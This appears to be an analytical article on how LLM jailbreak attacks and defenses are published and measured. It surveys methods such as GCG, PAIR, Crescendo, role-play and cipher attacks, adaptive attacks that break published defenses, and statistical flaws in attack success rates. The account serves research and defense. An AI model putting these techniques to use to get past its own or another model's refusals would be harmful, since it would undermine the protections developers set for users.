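# How the publication cycle of LLM jailbreak attacks and defenses shapes what is known

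## Jailbreaks, defenses and the steps of the publication cycle

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Users began trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, soon after its release in November 2022, and researchers at universities and companies began studying them within months. Since then, researchers have steadily published attacks on large language models (LLMs), along with a smaller number of defenses, which are measures of any kind intended to stop such attacks. They develop defenses in response to attacks, then develop new attacks that break those defenses. Much of what the public knows about how well LLMs resist jailbreaks comes from this exchange.

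### Refusal training and how a jailbreak gets around it

An LLM gains most of its abilities in pre-training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of internet text. It also picks up hazardous knowledge from that text. Developers then train the model further, in stages described in the taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. They show the model examples of good answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use the second model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Refusal training is the part that teaches the model to turn down certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but it doesn't remove the hazardous knowledge. Javier Rando, in a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, describes refusal as a security feature that developers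 put on top of models that still have this knowledge and can use it.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave an early formal definition of a jailbreak. The attacker submits P′, a modified version of a request P that the model refuses, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. Their attacker can only type into a chat window and has no access to the model's internals. They proposed two reasons why these attacks work so often. First, developers train a single model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, so a prompt can set one aim against the other. Second, pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an odd format without having learned to refuse it there. They called this mismatched generalization. Attacks built on these ideas worked on over 96 percent of the requests they tried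 against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, including all 32 they had adapted from the companies' own safety testing. The result on those 32 is more telling because the companies had trained against requests of just that kind.

Prompt injection resembles jailbreaking but is a different problem. A third party hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of blog posts, recounts coining the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs hostile input as code. NIST points to the same underlying flaw, that an LLM receives data and instructions through one channel. Usage is not settled. Willison's definition covers any case where untrusted text is combined with a developer's trusted prompt, while NIST calls the hidden kind "indirect"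 prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by victim. In a jailbreak the user defies the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user.

In March 2024, Willison thought the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, while an assistant hijacked by prompt injection could forward someone's private mail. Models have become far more capable since, so his view of jailbreaks is now dated. The techniques for the two attacks overlap enough, though, that researchers often test defenses against both in the same study.

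### Families of attack and defense

Hand-written attacks came first. A person wraps the request in role play or a persuasive pretext, or puts it into a cipher or a language that safety training hardly covered.

In automated search, a program writes the jailbreak prompts. GCG, a method from July 2023, uses a model's gradients (internal signals that show how changing the input would shift the output) to find a string of near-gibberish that the attacker appends to the request. GCG is slow. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each to produce a string of 20 tokens. Other programs, such as PAIR from later in 2023, use one LLM to draft prompts and revise them based on the target model's replies.

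Multi-turn attacks, such as Crescendo from 2024, spread the request over a conversation in which each message goes a little further than the last. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) divide attacks more finely, into seven types, and note that most published attacks need only ordinary access to a chat window or programming interface.

The easiest defense is to add warnings or reminders to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's words. Developers can also change the model itself through further training, often by including known attacks in the training data so that the model learns to resist them. A filter is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that screens the LLM's inputs or outputs. A few defenses against prompt injection instead rely on a secret, such as a hidden test phrase that a hijacked model would fail to repeat.

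Each option has drawbacks. Developers have to repeat further training, the largest group of defenses that Xu and colleagues list, for every new model. Methods that run extra checks on each query make the service slower and more expensive.

### The vocabulary of a test

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack works. If a researcher tries an attack on N requests, and writes S = 1 for each success and S = 0 for each failure, then

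ASR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N.

A judge decides each S. The judge can be a person, a rule such as a search for stock refusal phrases, or another LLM. In Xu and colleagues' formal definition, the judge compares the response with the original harmful request and never sees the disguised prompt, because the disguise may hide what the attacker wanted. Judges make mistakes, and different judges can produce different success rates from the same responses. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they get 10 attempts, a figure that isn't directly comparable with a single-attempt rate.

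A static evaluation tests a defense on a fixed set of attacks that researchers made before the defense existed. In an adaptive attack, someone with substantial resources designs or tunes the attack against the specific defense being tested. The difference is large in practice because a defense can be trained to stop every attack in the fixed set and still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

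The kind of model being tested also matters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so other researchers can repeat a test on the same system, compute its gradients, or retrain it until the refusals disappear. Researchers can reach a closed model only through its company's service. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that companies update many closed models without announcing it, which leaves outsiders unsure what they tested. However, strings that GCG finds on an open-weight model sometimes work on closed models too.

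### The older research on image classifiers

The dispute over static and adaptive tests predates chatbots. From about 2013 researchers studied adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a classifier to mislabel them. The problem was well defined. An attacker could shift each pixel by at most a set amount, success meant a wrong label, and a program using little computation could follow the gradient to find better attacks than any person could. Even so, variants of simple, known attacks kept breaking published defenses. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who helped break many of them, also co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* and *Position*. According to Nasr and colleagues, the field first approached LLMs as if they were image classifiers, and GCG is a product of that approach. The approach only partly worked for LLMs. Text does not vary smoothly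 as pixel values do, and Rando and colleagues add that "harmful" output has no formal definition and that nobody has found a sensible limit on what an attacker may type.

### How the cycle runs

The cycle starts when somebody posts an attack, which in 2023 was often on a forum. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts, traced one family of prompts to a Reddit post of January 8, 2023. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord channels about a month later. Prompt families tended to reach websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. Researchers usually post their attacks as preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed.

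A company may respond to an attack by retraining its model or adding a filter, with or without telling anyone. Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models after both companies had updated them against jailbreaks, and the models were still vulnerable. Academics respond with defense papers. Most test their defense on a static set of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program that they run on a small budget without adjusting it to the defense. These tests often produce attack success rates near zero, which the papers then report.

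Later, researchers try harder to break the defense. Nasr and colleagues recount a small example of the whole cycle in the history of defenses that add instructions to the prompt. Developers first added short prohibitions, and attackers learned to countermand them. Researchers responded with more elaborate wording. One such defense, Spotlighting (2024), marks the trusted text with special symbols and tells the model to attend to it; another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Success rates against these two defenses were as low as 1 percent with a benchmark's static attacks but rose above 95 percent with an adaptive search. The same team broke 12 defenses, most of them with success rates above 90 percent.

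Benchmarks are shared test sets, and the best known in this field are AdvBench (2023), HarmBench (2024) and JailbreakBench (2024). They supply harmful requests, and some also include working versions of published attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an engineer adds an attack by reading the paper, rewriting the method to fit the benchmark's code and checking the result against the published figures, so the attack arrives weeks or months after publication. The paper's own system gives the job to AI agents, which took 28 minutes per attack on average. Once an attack is in the collection, researchers can train a defense on it or design around it, so the next defense is tested on attacks that were already public. According to Rando's post, researchers still use the original GCG to check robustness, despite its slightly improved successors.

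Many attacks never complete the publication cycle. If a company quietly blocks an attack on a closed model, no defense paper appears and nobody outside the company learns what changed.

### Who takes part

Academics write many of the papers, and they gain publications and whatever understanding the work brings. Company staff publish too. *The Attacker Moves Second* has 14 authors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have an interest in finding flaws in their employers' products before criminals do.

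Hobbyists took part from the start. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a site that ran from early 2023 to 2024, where users uploaded universal jailbreaks (single methods that unlock a wide range of forbidden help) and voted on whether they worked. Contributors got working prompts and some standing among their peers. Money was also a motive. Websites began to package jailbreak prompts and models together as a service, and more than 500 people entered a competition run by Nasr and colleagues with a $20,000 prize fund. On a subset of the tests, the team's automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

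Security firms sell detection tools and can build a reputation by finding flaws. Willison has warned their customers that a product trained on jailbreaks may miss prompt injections entirely.

Government testers want to know how much effort an attack takes, which a success rate does not measure. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that every leading model remained open to jailbreaks, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months (Davies, 2025). A table of final outcomes would show no change over that period, since every system could still be jailbroken.

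### Timeline, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison coins the term "prompt injection" |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and jailbreaks for it soon spread on social media |
| Early 2023 | JailbreakChat opens; prompt families spread from Reddit and Discord |
| July 2023 | Wei and colleagues publish their account of why safety training fails; GCG appears in the same month |
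| Late 2023 | PAIR and similar programs use one LLM to attack another |
| 2024 | HarmBench and JailbreakBench offer shared tests; multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo appear |
| March 2025 | NIST publishes a taxonomy that covers jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| October 2025 | Nasr and colleagues break 12 published defenses |
| December 2025 | Davies reports that jailbreaks take longer to find on some models but still exist for all |
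| 2026 | Fang and colleagues automate the step from attack paper to benchmark; the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 raises the question of how to score a jailbreak's severity |

The survey by Xu and colleagues lists 34 attacks (9 from 2023, 17 from 2024 and 8 from 2025) and 20 defenses from 2022 to 2025. The surveyors picked these methods as representative, so the counts give only a rough idea of the volume of work, and the drop in 2025 may reflect their selection more than a change in the field. They attribute the imbalance between attacks and defenses partly to the fact that a defender has to think of every way through, while an attacker needs only one.

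## Why attack papers multiply: novelty, speed and venues

To publish a jailbreak, a researcher has to show that one input gets past a model's refusals, but to publish a defense, they have to persuade reviewers that no input does, at least among the kinds of attack the paper considers. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) describes attack claims as existential and defense claims as implicitly universal. This difference partly explains why attack papers outnumber defense papers, although the measured size of the gap depends heavily on who does the counting.

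### What an attack paper needs

Testing an attack takes little computing power. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight published attacks with 50 harmful requests on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which fit on a single good graphics card. With their settings, PAIR draws at most nine responses per request from the target model, so running it on all 50 requests takes at most 450 responses, plus the computation for the helper models that write and score the prompts.

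Researchers don't run out of targets either, because companies keep releasing models and new ways to use them. Zhang notes that applying a known technique to a new target can count as a contribution. If the target is a famous product, the paper also has a ready-made story, in which an assumption behind people's trust in the product turns out to be false. Zhang thinks reviewers find such a surprise easier to assess than a modest improvement in a system's protection.

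Reviewers can compare attacks by their success rates. If a new method scores 85 percent and the best older one scores 80 percent, the result looks like progress, but a lead that small may be noise or a product of the test settings. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks under common conditions because earlier papers had tested theirs in isolation, with inconsistent settings or few comparisons. It found that some attacks based on simple heuristics had high success rates but were easy for defenses to block.

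### What reviewers ask of a defense

A defense author faces a much larger job. The test grid in *JailbreakRadar* has 17 attacks, nine models and 160 forbidden questions, so testing one defense with one attempt per combination would take 24,480 attempts. The author would still have to check that the defense leaves ordinary requests alone and doesn't slow the model too much. Even then, the results would cover only attacks that already existed. Nasr and colleagues want authors to run adaptive attacks as well, and to release defenses simple enough for people to probe by hand.

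According to *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, an opinion post on a personal blog, reviewers who see a defense that blocks 95 percent of attacks ask about the other 5 percent, then about an attack that came out two weeks earlier, and then about other models and media. The blogger has spoken to several researchers who left defense work because defenses were much harder to publish than attacks. The post compares a year spent building a defense that reviewers reject with three months spent finding an attack that they accept.

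The post is testimony about how the imbalance feels to people who work on defenses. The blogger doesn't name the researchers, quote any reviews or give acceptance figures, so the post can't show how often reviewers reject defenses for these reasons or whether the rejected papers deserved better. The blogger accepts that defenses need rigorous tests but objects to reviewers who expect a defense to solve the whole problem. The blogger would rather read about a defense that stops 60 percent of known attacks, with an explanation of its failures on the rest, than about one reported to stop 95 percent on a narrow benchmark.

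Reviewers have reason to be suspicious of new defenses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that before LLMs took over the field, researchers used adaptive attacks to bypass more than 50 defenses published at leading machine-learning venues. It predicts that fewer people will do this for LLM defenses, because the models are expensive to run and many researchers will lack the money or the incentive. If nobody is likely to re-test a defense after publication, reviewers have more reason to be strict beforehand.

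Zhang's figures on venues only partly fit the blogger's account. Zhang took 16 surveys of AI security and classified the papers they cite as attacks or defenses. Security conferences had 189 attack papers and 90 defense papers. But NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the three leading general machine-learning conferences, had slightly more defenses than attacks, with 0.82, 0.84 and 0.95 attack papers per defense paper, respectively. That would be surprising if their reviewers routinely rejected defenses. However, Zhang counted only papers that the surveys cited, and most of those surveys cover topics other than jailbreaks. Submission and rejection figures for jailbreak defenses would show whether reviewers routinely reject them, but neither Zhang nor the blogger has those figures.

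Zhang adds that companies often don't publish their defenses, while outsiders who break a company's model can publish the result, so the literature may make defenses look rarer than they are.

Zhang considers two objections to the call for more defense research. The first is that researchers in a young field have to learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so a surplus of attack papers may be healthy. Zhang replies that researchers have studied some threats, such as adversarial examples, for many years, and that the gap in the survey data widened as the field grew, most clearly from 2017 to 2022. This reply is weaker for jailbreaks, because the systems under attack have changed from chatbots to agents in about three years. The second objection is that defenses exist but are hard to put into products, so more papers wouldn't help much. Zhang partly accepts this, but replies that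 other researchers can't examine or build on private engineering.

### How many papers there are

There is no reliable count of jailbreak papers by year. The nearest substitute is *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks. It analyzes 932 papers about attacks on LLMs, including 3 from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026. The collection also covers prompt injection and attacks that leak data or waste computing power, but 712 of the papers mention jailbreaking techniques.

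Output has clearly grown, but probably not a hundredfold. All 932 papers come from one list, the *Language Model Security Database*, run by Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools that doesn't publish its criteria for including papers. Iyer and colleagues checked the list against an independent survey and found only 8 of the 26 attack papers that should have been on it. They also consulted it in April 2026, so their count for the last half-year covers little more than half of that period. By September 9 the list had 985 entries, only 53 more than the number they had used. That is a strange slowdown after 305 papers in a few months, and it suggests the figures partly reflect how quickly Promptfoo adds papers.

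Conference records are more complete but cover less of the field. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, an LLM used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. Safety papers of all kinds rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, and had reached 999 in 2026 before that year's NeurIPS. The post gives topic totals only for all years combined, with 286 papers on red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and 199 on safeguards. The count excludes preprints and workshop papers, where much jailbreak research first appears.

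The longest-running list, Nicholas Carlini's, covers papers on adversarial examples, a subject close to jailbreaks. It had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda University's continuation of the list, which uses a text classifier trained on Carlini's entries to pick new papers, had added 2,806 by September 1, 2026, including 226 from August. The list shows how large this kind of literature can become, but it doesn't count jailbreak papers separately.

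The balance between attack and defense papers is better documented than the number published each year. For *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched six databases for work on jailbreaks from 2022 to 2026, then removed duplicates and out-of-scope papers.

| Source | What it counted | Attack | Defense | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
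| Mia and colleagues | Candidates found by the search | 271 | 88 | 3.1 |
| Mia and colleagues | Distinct methods kept after screening | 116 | 63 | 1.8 |
| Zhang | Papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security | 644 | 518 | 1.2 |
| Zhang | Of those, papers from security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.1 |
| Zhang | Of those, papers from AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.1 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Red-teaming and safeguards papers at three conferences | 286 | 199 | 1.4 |

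Every row has more attacks than defenses, but the ratios depend on the choice of sources. One of Zhang's 16 surveys covers black-box attacks, which need no access to a model's internals, and cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another covers certified robustness, the study of mathematical guarantees, and cites 162 defenses and 19 attacks. Replacing either with a survey on another topic would noticeably change the total. Zhang also looked at four surveys of LLM security, whose ratios range from 0.81 to 5.13.

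Survey writers can also create an imbalance between attack and defense papers by choosing the most novel work. *SoK: Evolution, Security, and Fundamental Properties of Transactional Systems* (2026), a survey from a different branch of computer security, started with 163 papers, 34 percent mainly about attacks and 43 percent mainly about defenses. Among the 41 papers its authors selected for close study, 46 percent were mainly about attacks and 32 percent mainly about defenses. They attributed the change to the greater novelty and impact of work that demonstrates a new threat. Reviewers and readers who value novelty probably make similar choices.

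### New vulnerabilities and better exploits

Rando, who also writes attack papers, argues in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post for the ICLR blog track, that jailbreak research has become a new ImageNet competition. Research teams competed for years to raise their accuracy scores on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. Rando thinks jailbreak researchers now compete over attack success rates in the same way and learn little about why safeguards fail.

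Rando separates finding a new vulnerability from finding a better way to exploit an old one. The first jailbreaks showed that refusal training fails when someone manipulates the input. GCG and the programs that use one LLM to attack another also mattered because they were new ways to exploit models at scale. Rando objects to papers that slightly alter a method already known to work on a model and report a gain of about 5 percent. New fictional scenarios for role-play attacks are the most common example.

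Rando draws a comparison with buffer overflows, a classic software flaw. A program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory, which can let an attacker take control. After an early article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", explained how to exploit this, security researchers did not write hundreds of academic papers on further overflows. Rando writes that the contributions that mattered were new kinds of exploit and new defenses. One such exploit, return-into-libc, reuses code already in the computer's memory. One such defense is stack canaries, marker values that reveal when something has overwritten the memory around them.

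The analogy is imperfect because a programmer can tell whether two overflows depend on the same mistake, but there is no agreed test of whether two jailbreaks exploit the same vulnerability. Nearly every later attack fits one of the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, conflicting aims and mismatched generalization, so on their account almost none would be new. Iyer and colleagues sorted 2,521 distinct attacks into a finer scheme with 507 categories, and 1,133 of the attacks, or 45 percent, still counted as novel after checks. They call that an upper bound. They also report a novelty rate of around 18 percent since 2023, but this appears to be a share of all mentions of attacks, including old attacks that researchers ran for comparison, so it doesn't show that four out of five new attacks are copies.

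On ICLR Blogposts, Rando also argues that to deserve a place at a main conference, a jailbreak paper should break a model or defense that people claim is robust, using requests that the developer's policy really forbids. Otherwise the findings probably won't carry over to other systems. The target matters because some models, such as Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023, have weak safeguards. When Nguyen and colleagues sent it their 50 requests with no jailbreak, one of their judges still scored 24 percent of the responses as successful attacks.

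Rando also asks authors not to iterate on known vulnerabilities, whether with another fictional scenario or another way to encode a request. The same applies to papers that make a small change to get an attack working again after a company blocks it, since researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Attacks that intervene in a model's internal activations were still new enough to qualify when Rando wrote.

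The other good reason to write an attack paper is to study a new kind of system. Rando mentions models that accept images as well as text, and agents, which were still forthcoming at the time. Research has moved somewhat in this direction. According to Iyer and colleagues, attacks that aim to get around safety training fell from 92 to 74 percent of distinct attacks between late 2023 and early 2026, while attacks that hijack a system or its tools rose from 5 to 16 percent. Part of that shift came before Rando's post, and the spread of agents may explain it better than the post does.

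The post includes three objections from colleagues, with replies. The first is that researchers judge their own work badly and will each decide that theirs is the paper worth writing, so reviewers should help decide. Rando agrees, but thinks that self-examination still helps and suggests talking to outsiders while a project is taking shape. His reply does not address the incentive problem. A student who needs a publication may write a paper despite knowing that it is incremental.

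The next objection is that incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that could lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this but answers that the same people could often achieve more on a different problem. That may be true of experienced researchers, but a newcomer with little money and no access to a large model has fewer options, and a small attack paper is a manageable way to learn the methods.

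Others told Rando that systems are getting harder to break. Rando answers that most of the improvement comes from closed systems with many components, which protect users but make it harder to tell whether anyone understands the problem better.

### From preprint to workshop to conference

Most attack papers first appear as preprints on arXiv, a free server. Volunteer moderators and screening software check that a submission meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't test whether the results are correct, so they wouldn't catch an inflated attack success rate. AI-written submissions have added to the moderators' workload. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who post unchecked LLM output risk a year's suspension, but only if the evidence is beyond dispute, such as references to papers that don't exist.

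The next step is often a workshop, a small meeting attached to a conference, usually with short reviews and a fairly high chance of acceptance. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can improve a paper after the discussion and submit it to a conference later. DeepInception, a role-play attack from 2023, appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024.

At the main conference several reviewers read the paper, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions. Reviewers check whether the idea is new, the comparisons are fair and the claims follow from the results. They seldom rerun the experiments, so an accepted paper may contain results that no one else has reproduced.

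Formal publication takes time. PAIR was circulating by late 2023 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. Crescendo dates from 2024 and reached USENIX Security, a leading security conference, in 2025. GCG shows how little this delay matters to an attack's influence. Iyer and colleagues found references to it in 376 of the 932 papers they examined, yet their bibliography lists no conference or journal for it.

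Publishing quickly has advantages in this field. If an attack paper spends a year in review, the closed model it covers may have changed before publication. A preprint lets developers and other researchers learn about the problem while it still exists, and it establishes who found it first. Nasr and colleagues also argue that publishing attacks on defenses helps safety, because if such results stayed private, people would keep building and using defenses that only appear robust.

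The drawbacks of speed are harder to see in any one paper. Authors in a hurry may not notice that someone else has already described their attack, or may give it another name. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 names and AutoDAN, another automated attack, under 11, so it is hard to tell from titles whether two papers study the same attack. Unreviewed figures also end up in surveys. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024) covered the uses of LLMs in security work, a wider subject than jailbreaks, and 61 percent of its 127 papers were preprints.

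Some surveys use a substitute for peer review. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) accepted preprints from before 2025 only if they had at least 20 citations, and exempted newer ones because they had not had time to collect any. Citations show that people noticed a paper, so this test could easily admit a weak attack on a famous chatbot and exclude careful work on an obscure model.

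In late 2025 arXiv began requiring computer-science reviews (which include surveys) and position papers to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before submission. 404 Media at first made the change sound broader, then corrected its story. The Decoder reported arXiv's position that this was technically not a new rule, since neither type had ever been officially accepted content. LLMs had made such papers quick to produce, and arXiv considered many of the reviews little more than annotated bibliographies. Submissions had risen in every subject, but especially in computer science, according to an arXiv statement quoted by HKUST Library.

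The practice doesn't apply to papers on new attacks. Someone who raises an attack's success rate by five points can still post the result within days, while someone who surveys 40 such papers and finds that most repeat each other must first pass peer review. That slows the kind of writing most likely to discourage repetition. The loss may be small, though, since surveys are plentiful. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to LLM-based systems, covered 81 other reviews and related studies alongside its 198 papers on attacks and defenses.

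### Small novelty when agents write the variants

AI agents now generate variants of known attacks with little human help, which weakens the case for publishing a variant as a separate paper. When people had to write each one by hand, a new role-play scenario at least showed that someone had made an effort and that the model was still vulnerable. If a program can produce hundreds of scenarios overnight, one more adds very little, and it makes more sense to put the whole batch into a shared test set. Fang and colleagues' work on automatically converting papers into running code supports the same conclusion, although they warn that it could also make misuse easier.

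A small change can still be worth reporting if it succeeds where automated search has failed. Reviewers could require a new attack to beat what an agent finds with the same number of queries and the same amount of compute. Many five-point improvements would probably fail this test. An attack that passed would point to something the search had missed, which the authors could then try to explain.

Attacks that take less work should help defense research too. The prediction that few people would re-test LLM defenses depended on the work staying slow and laborious. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues (2025) asked models to break published defenses against adversarial examples. Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of them when it had to work with the researchers' original code, and 79 percent of a set that resembled the tidy puzzles used in hacking competitions. Models have improved a great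 deal since. A defense author can now have agents attack a method before submitting it, and a skeptical reader can do the same afterwards.

But agents haven't changed what counts toward a degree or a job. As long as conferences accept variants, making them easier to produce will mean more papers for reviewers and arXiv's volunteers to handle.

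## How attack success is measured

An attack success rate depends on the attack and the model, but also on which requests the researcher chose, how they ran the attack and how they judged the responses. If the researcher makes up to K attempts at each of N requests, the ASR formula becomes

ASR = (requests with at least one judged success in K attempts) / N.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that this success rate is a share of requests, not of responses, so an attack that gets one harmful response in 100 attempts at every request has a success rate of 100 percent. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found serious faults in the requests, in how attacks are run and in how responses are judged.

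### The requests

Most test sets contain 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often use only some of them to save computing power. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, and note that many papers explain their selection poorly or not at all. Small samples leave wide margins of error. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 42 to 58 percent. The real uncertainty is greater, because a model's replies vary and real users' requests differ from those in test sets.

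Take a new attack that scores 85 percent against an older one's 80, each on its own sample of 100 requests. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 percentage points. The lead of 5 points is therefore about 0.9 standard errors, and two equally good attacks would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Each attack would need roughly 440 requests before a lead of this size passed the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

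Both attacks usually run on the same requests, so a paired test is more suitable. It ignores the requests on which the attacks had the same result and compares the rest. If only the new attack succeeded on 15 requests and only the old one succeeded on 10, the new attack's lead of five is only one standard error (√25 = 5), which is weak evidence that it is better. If the new attack gained five requests and lost none, the evidence is stronger, but two equally good attacks would still produce a split that uneven about 6 percent of the time. To run this test, readers need the results for each request, which two published percentages don't provide.

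Adding requests to a test set improves it little if the requests are repetitive or unanswerable. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench were for bomb-making instructions, so the set is less varied than its size suggests. Another set included a request for a cancer diagnosis without listing any symptoms, which no model could give.

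Some requests used to test jailbreaks aren't forbidden. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the 160 questions that Chu and colleagues wrote for *JailbreakRadar*. Ten were about political activities, a category where Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Across all 160 questions, the share that counted as successes without a jailbreak ranged from 31 percent on Llama 2 to 52 percent on Vicuna.

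### How the attack runs

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied details that papers often leave out. These included the chat template (the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's), the numerical precision of the model's parameters, and the filter that removes tokens a user couldn't type. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent with a system prompt and was 47 percent without one. On an older Llama model, mishandling a single invisible whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate by 28 percent. A mistake like that produces no error message, so someone testing a defense could easily attribute the lower success rate to the defense. Shared benchmarks fix some of these details, but many new attacks still come with their own code.

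The number of attempts can matter even more. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts, and about an 87 percent chance in 100. Success rates measured with different numbers of attempts therefore can't be compared.

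Researchers have compared attacks' success rates even when the attacks had different numbers of attempts. Generation Exploitation, an attack from 2023, varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. Its paper reported a success rate of 89 percent, against 31 percent for GCG on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the new attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. With 392 responses, a request with a 1 percent chance of success per response would succeed at least once 98 percent of the time.

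The formula also assumes that all requests are equally hard. Suppose instead that half of them have a 4 percent chance per attempt and nothing works on the other half. The average is still 2 percent, and 10 attempts give 17 percent, almost the same as before. But 100 attempts give only 49 percent instead of 87. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by assuming that the requests' chances follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When K is large,

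ASR ≈ 1 − c × K^(−α),

where c is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so extra attempts help slowly. If α is 0.5, ten times as many attempts leave about a third as many requests unbroken. A single-attempt rate is therefore not enough to predict the rate at 100 attempts. The researcher also has to know how much the requests differ in difficulty.

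Since repetition works so well, an attack that gets 50 attempts should have to beat 50 plain repetitions of the request. Chouldechova and colleagues took the questions from Chu and colleagues' study and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 50 times, with settings that made its replies vary a lot. They counted successes on 83 percent of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88 percent, although with a slightly different judge.

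The number of responses each attack is allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64 percent of the time and the role-play attack DeepInception succeeded 32 percent of the time. When each was allowed up to five responses per request, the rewriting attack fell to 16 percent and DeepInception rose to 66 percent. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks allowed the same number of responses can also use different amounts of computation, because some do most of their computing before the target model answers.

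### Empty jailbreaks

Many early papers counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. One reported that translating requests into a language with little online text worked on GPT-4 43 percent of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They called such results empty jailbreaks, and built a test called StrongREJECT with 313 requests and a judge that scores how useful each response is:

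score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the program rescales those ratings to between 0 and 1. A refusal gets an overall score of 0, and so does a compliant answer with no usable content.

To check StrongREJECT's judge, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate responses, which produced 1,361 scores. Compared with these human scores, searching for refusal phrases overrated the responses by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1. StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.012, and HarmBench's judge did about as well. The team then tested 37 jailbreaks, and most scored far below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced them. But an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would still have averaged at least 0.95 on each of the three models.

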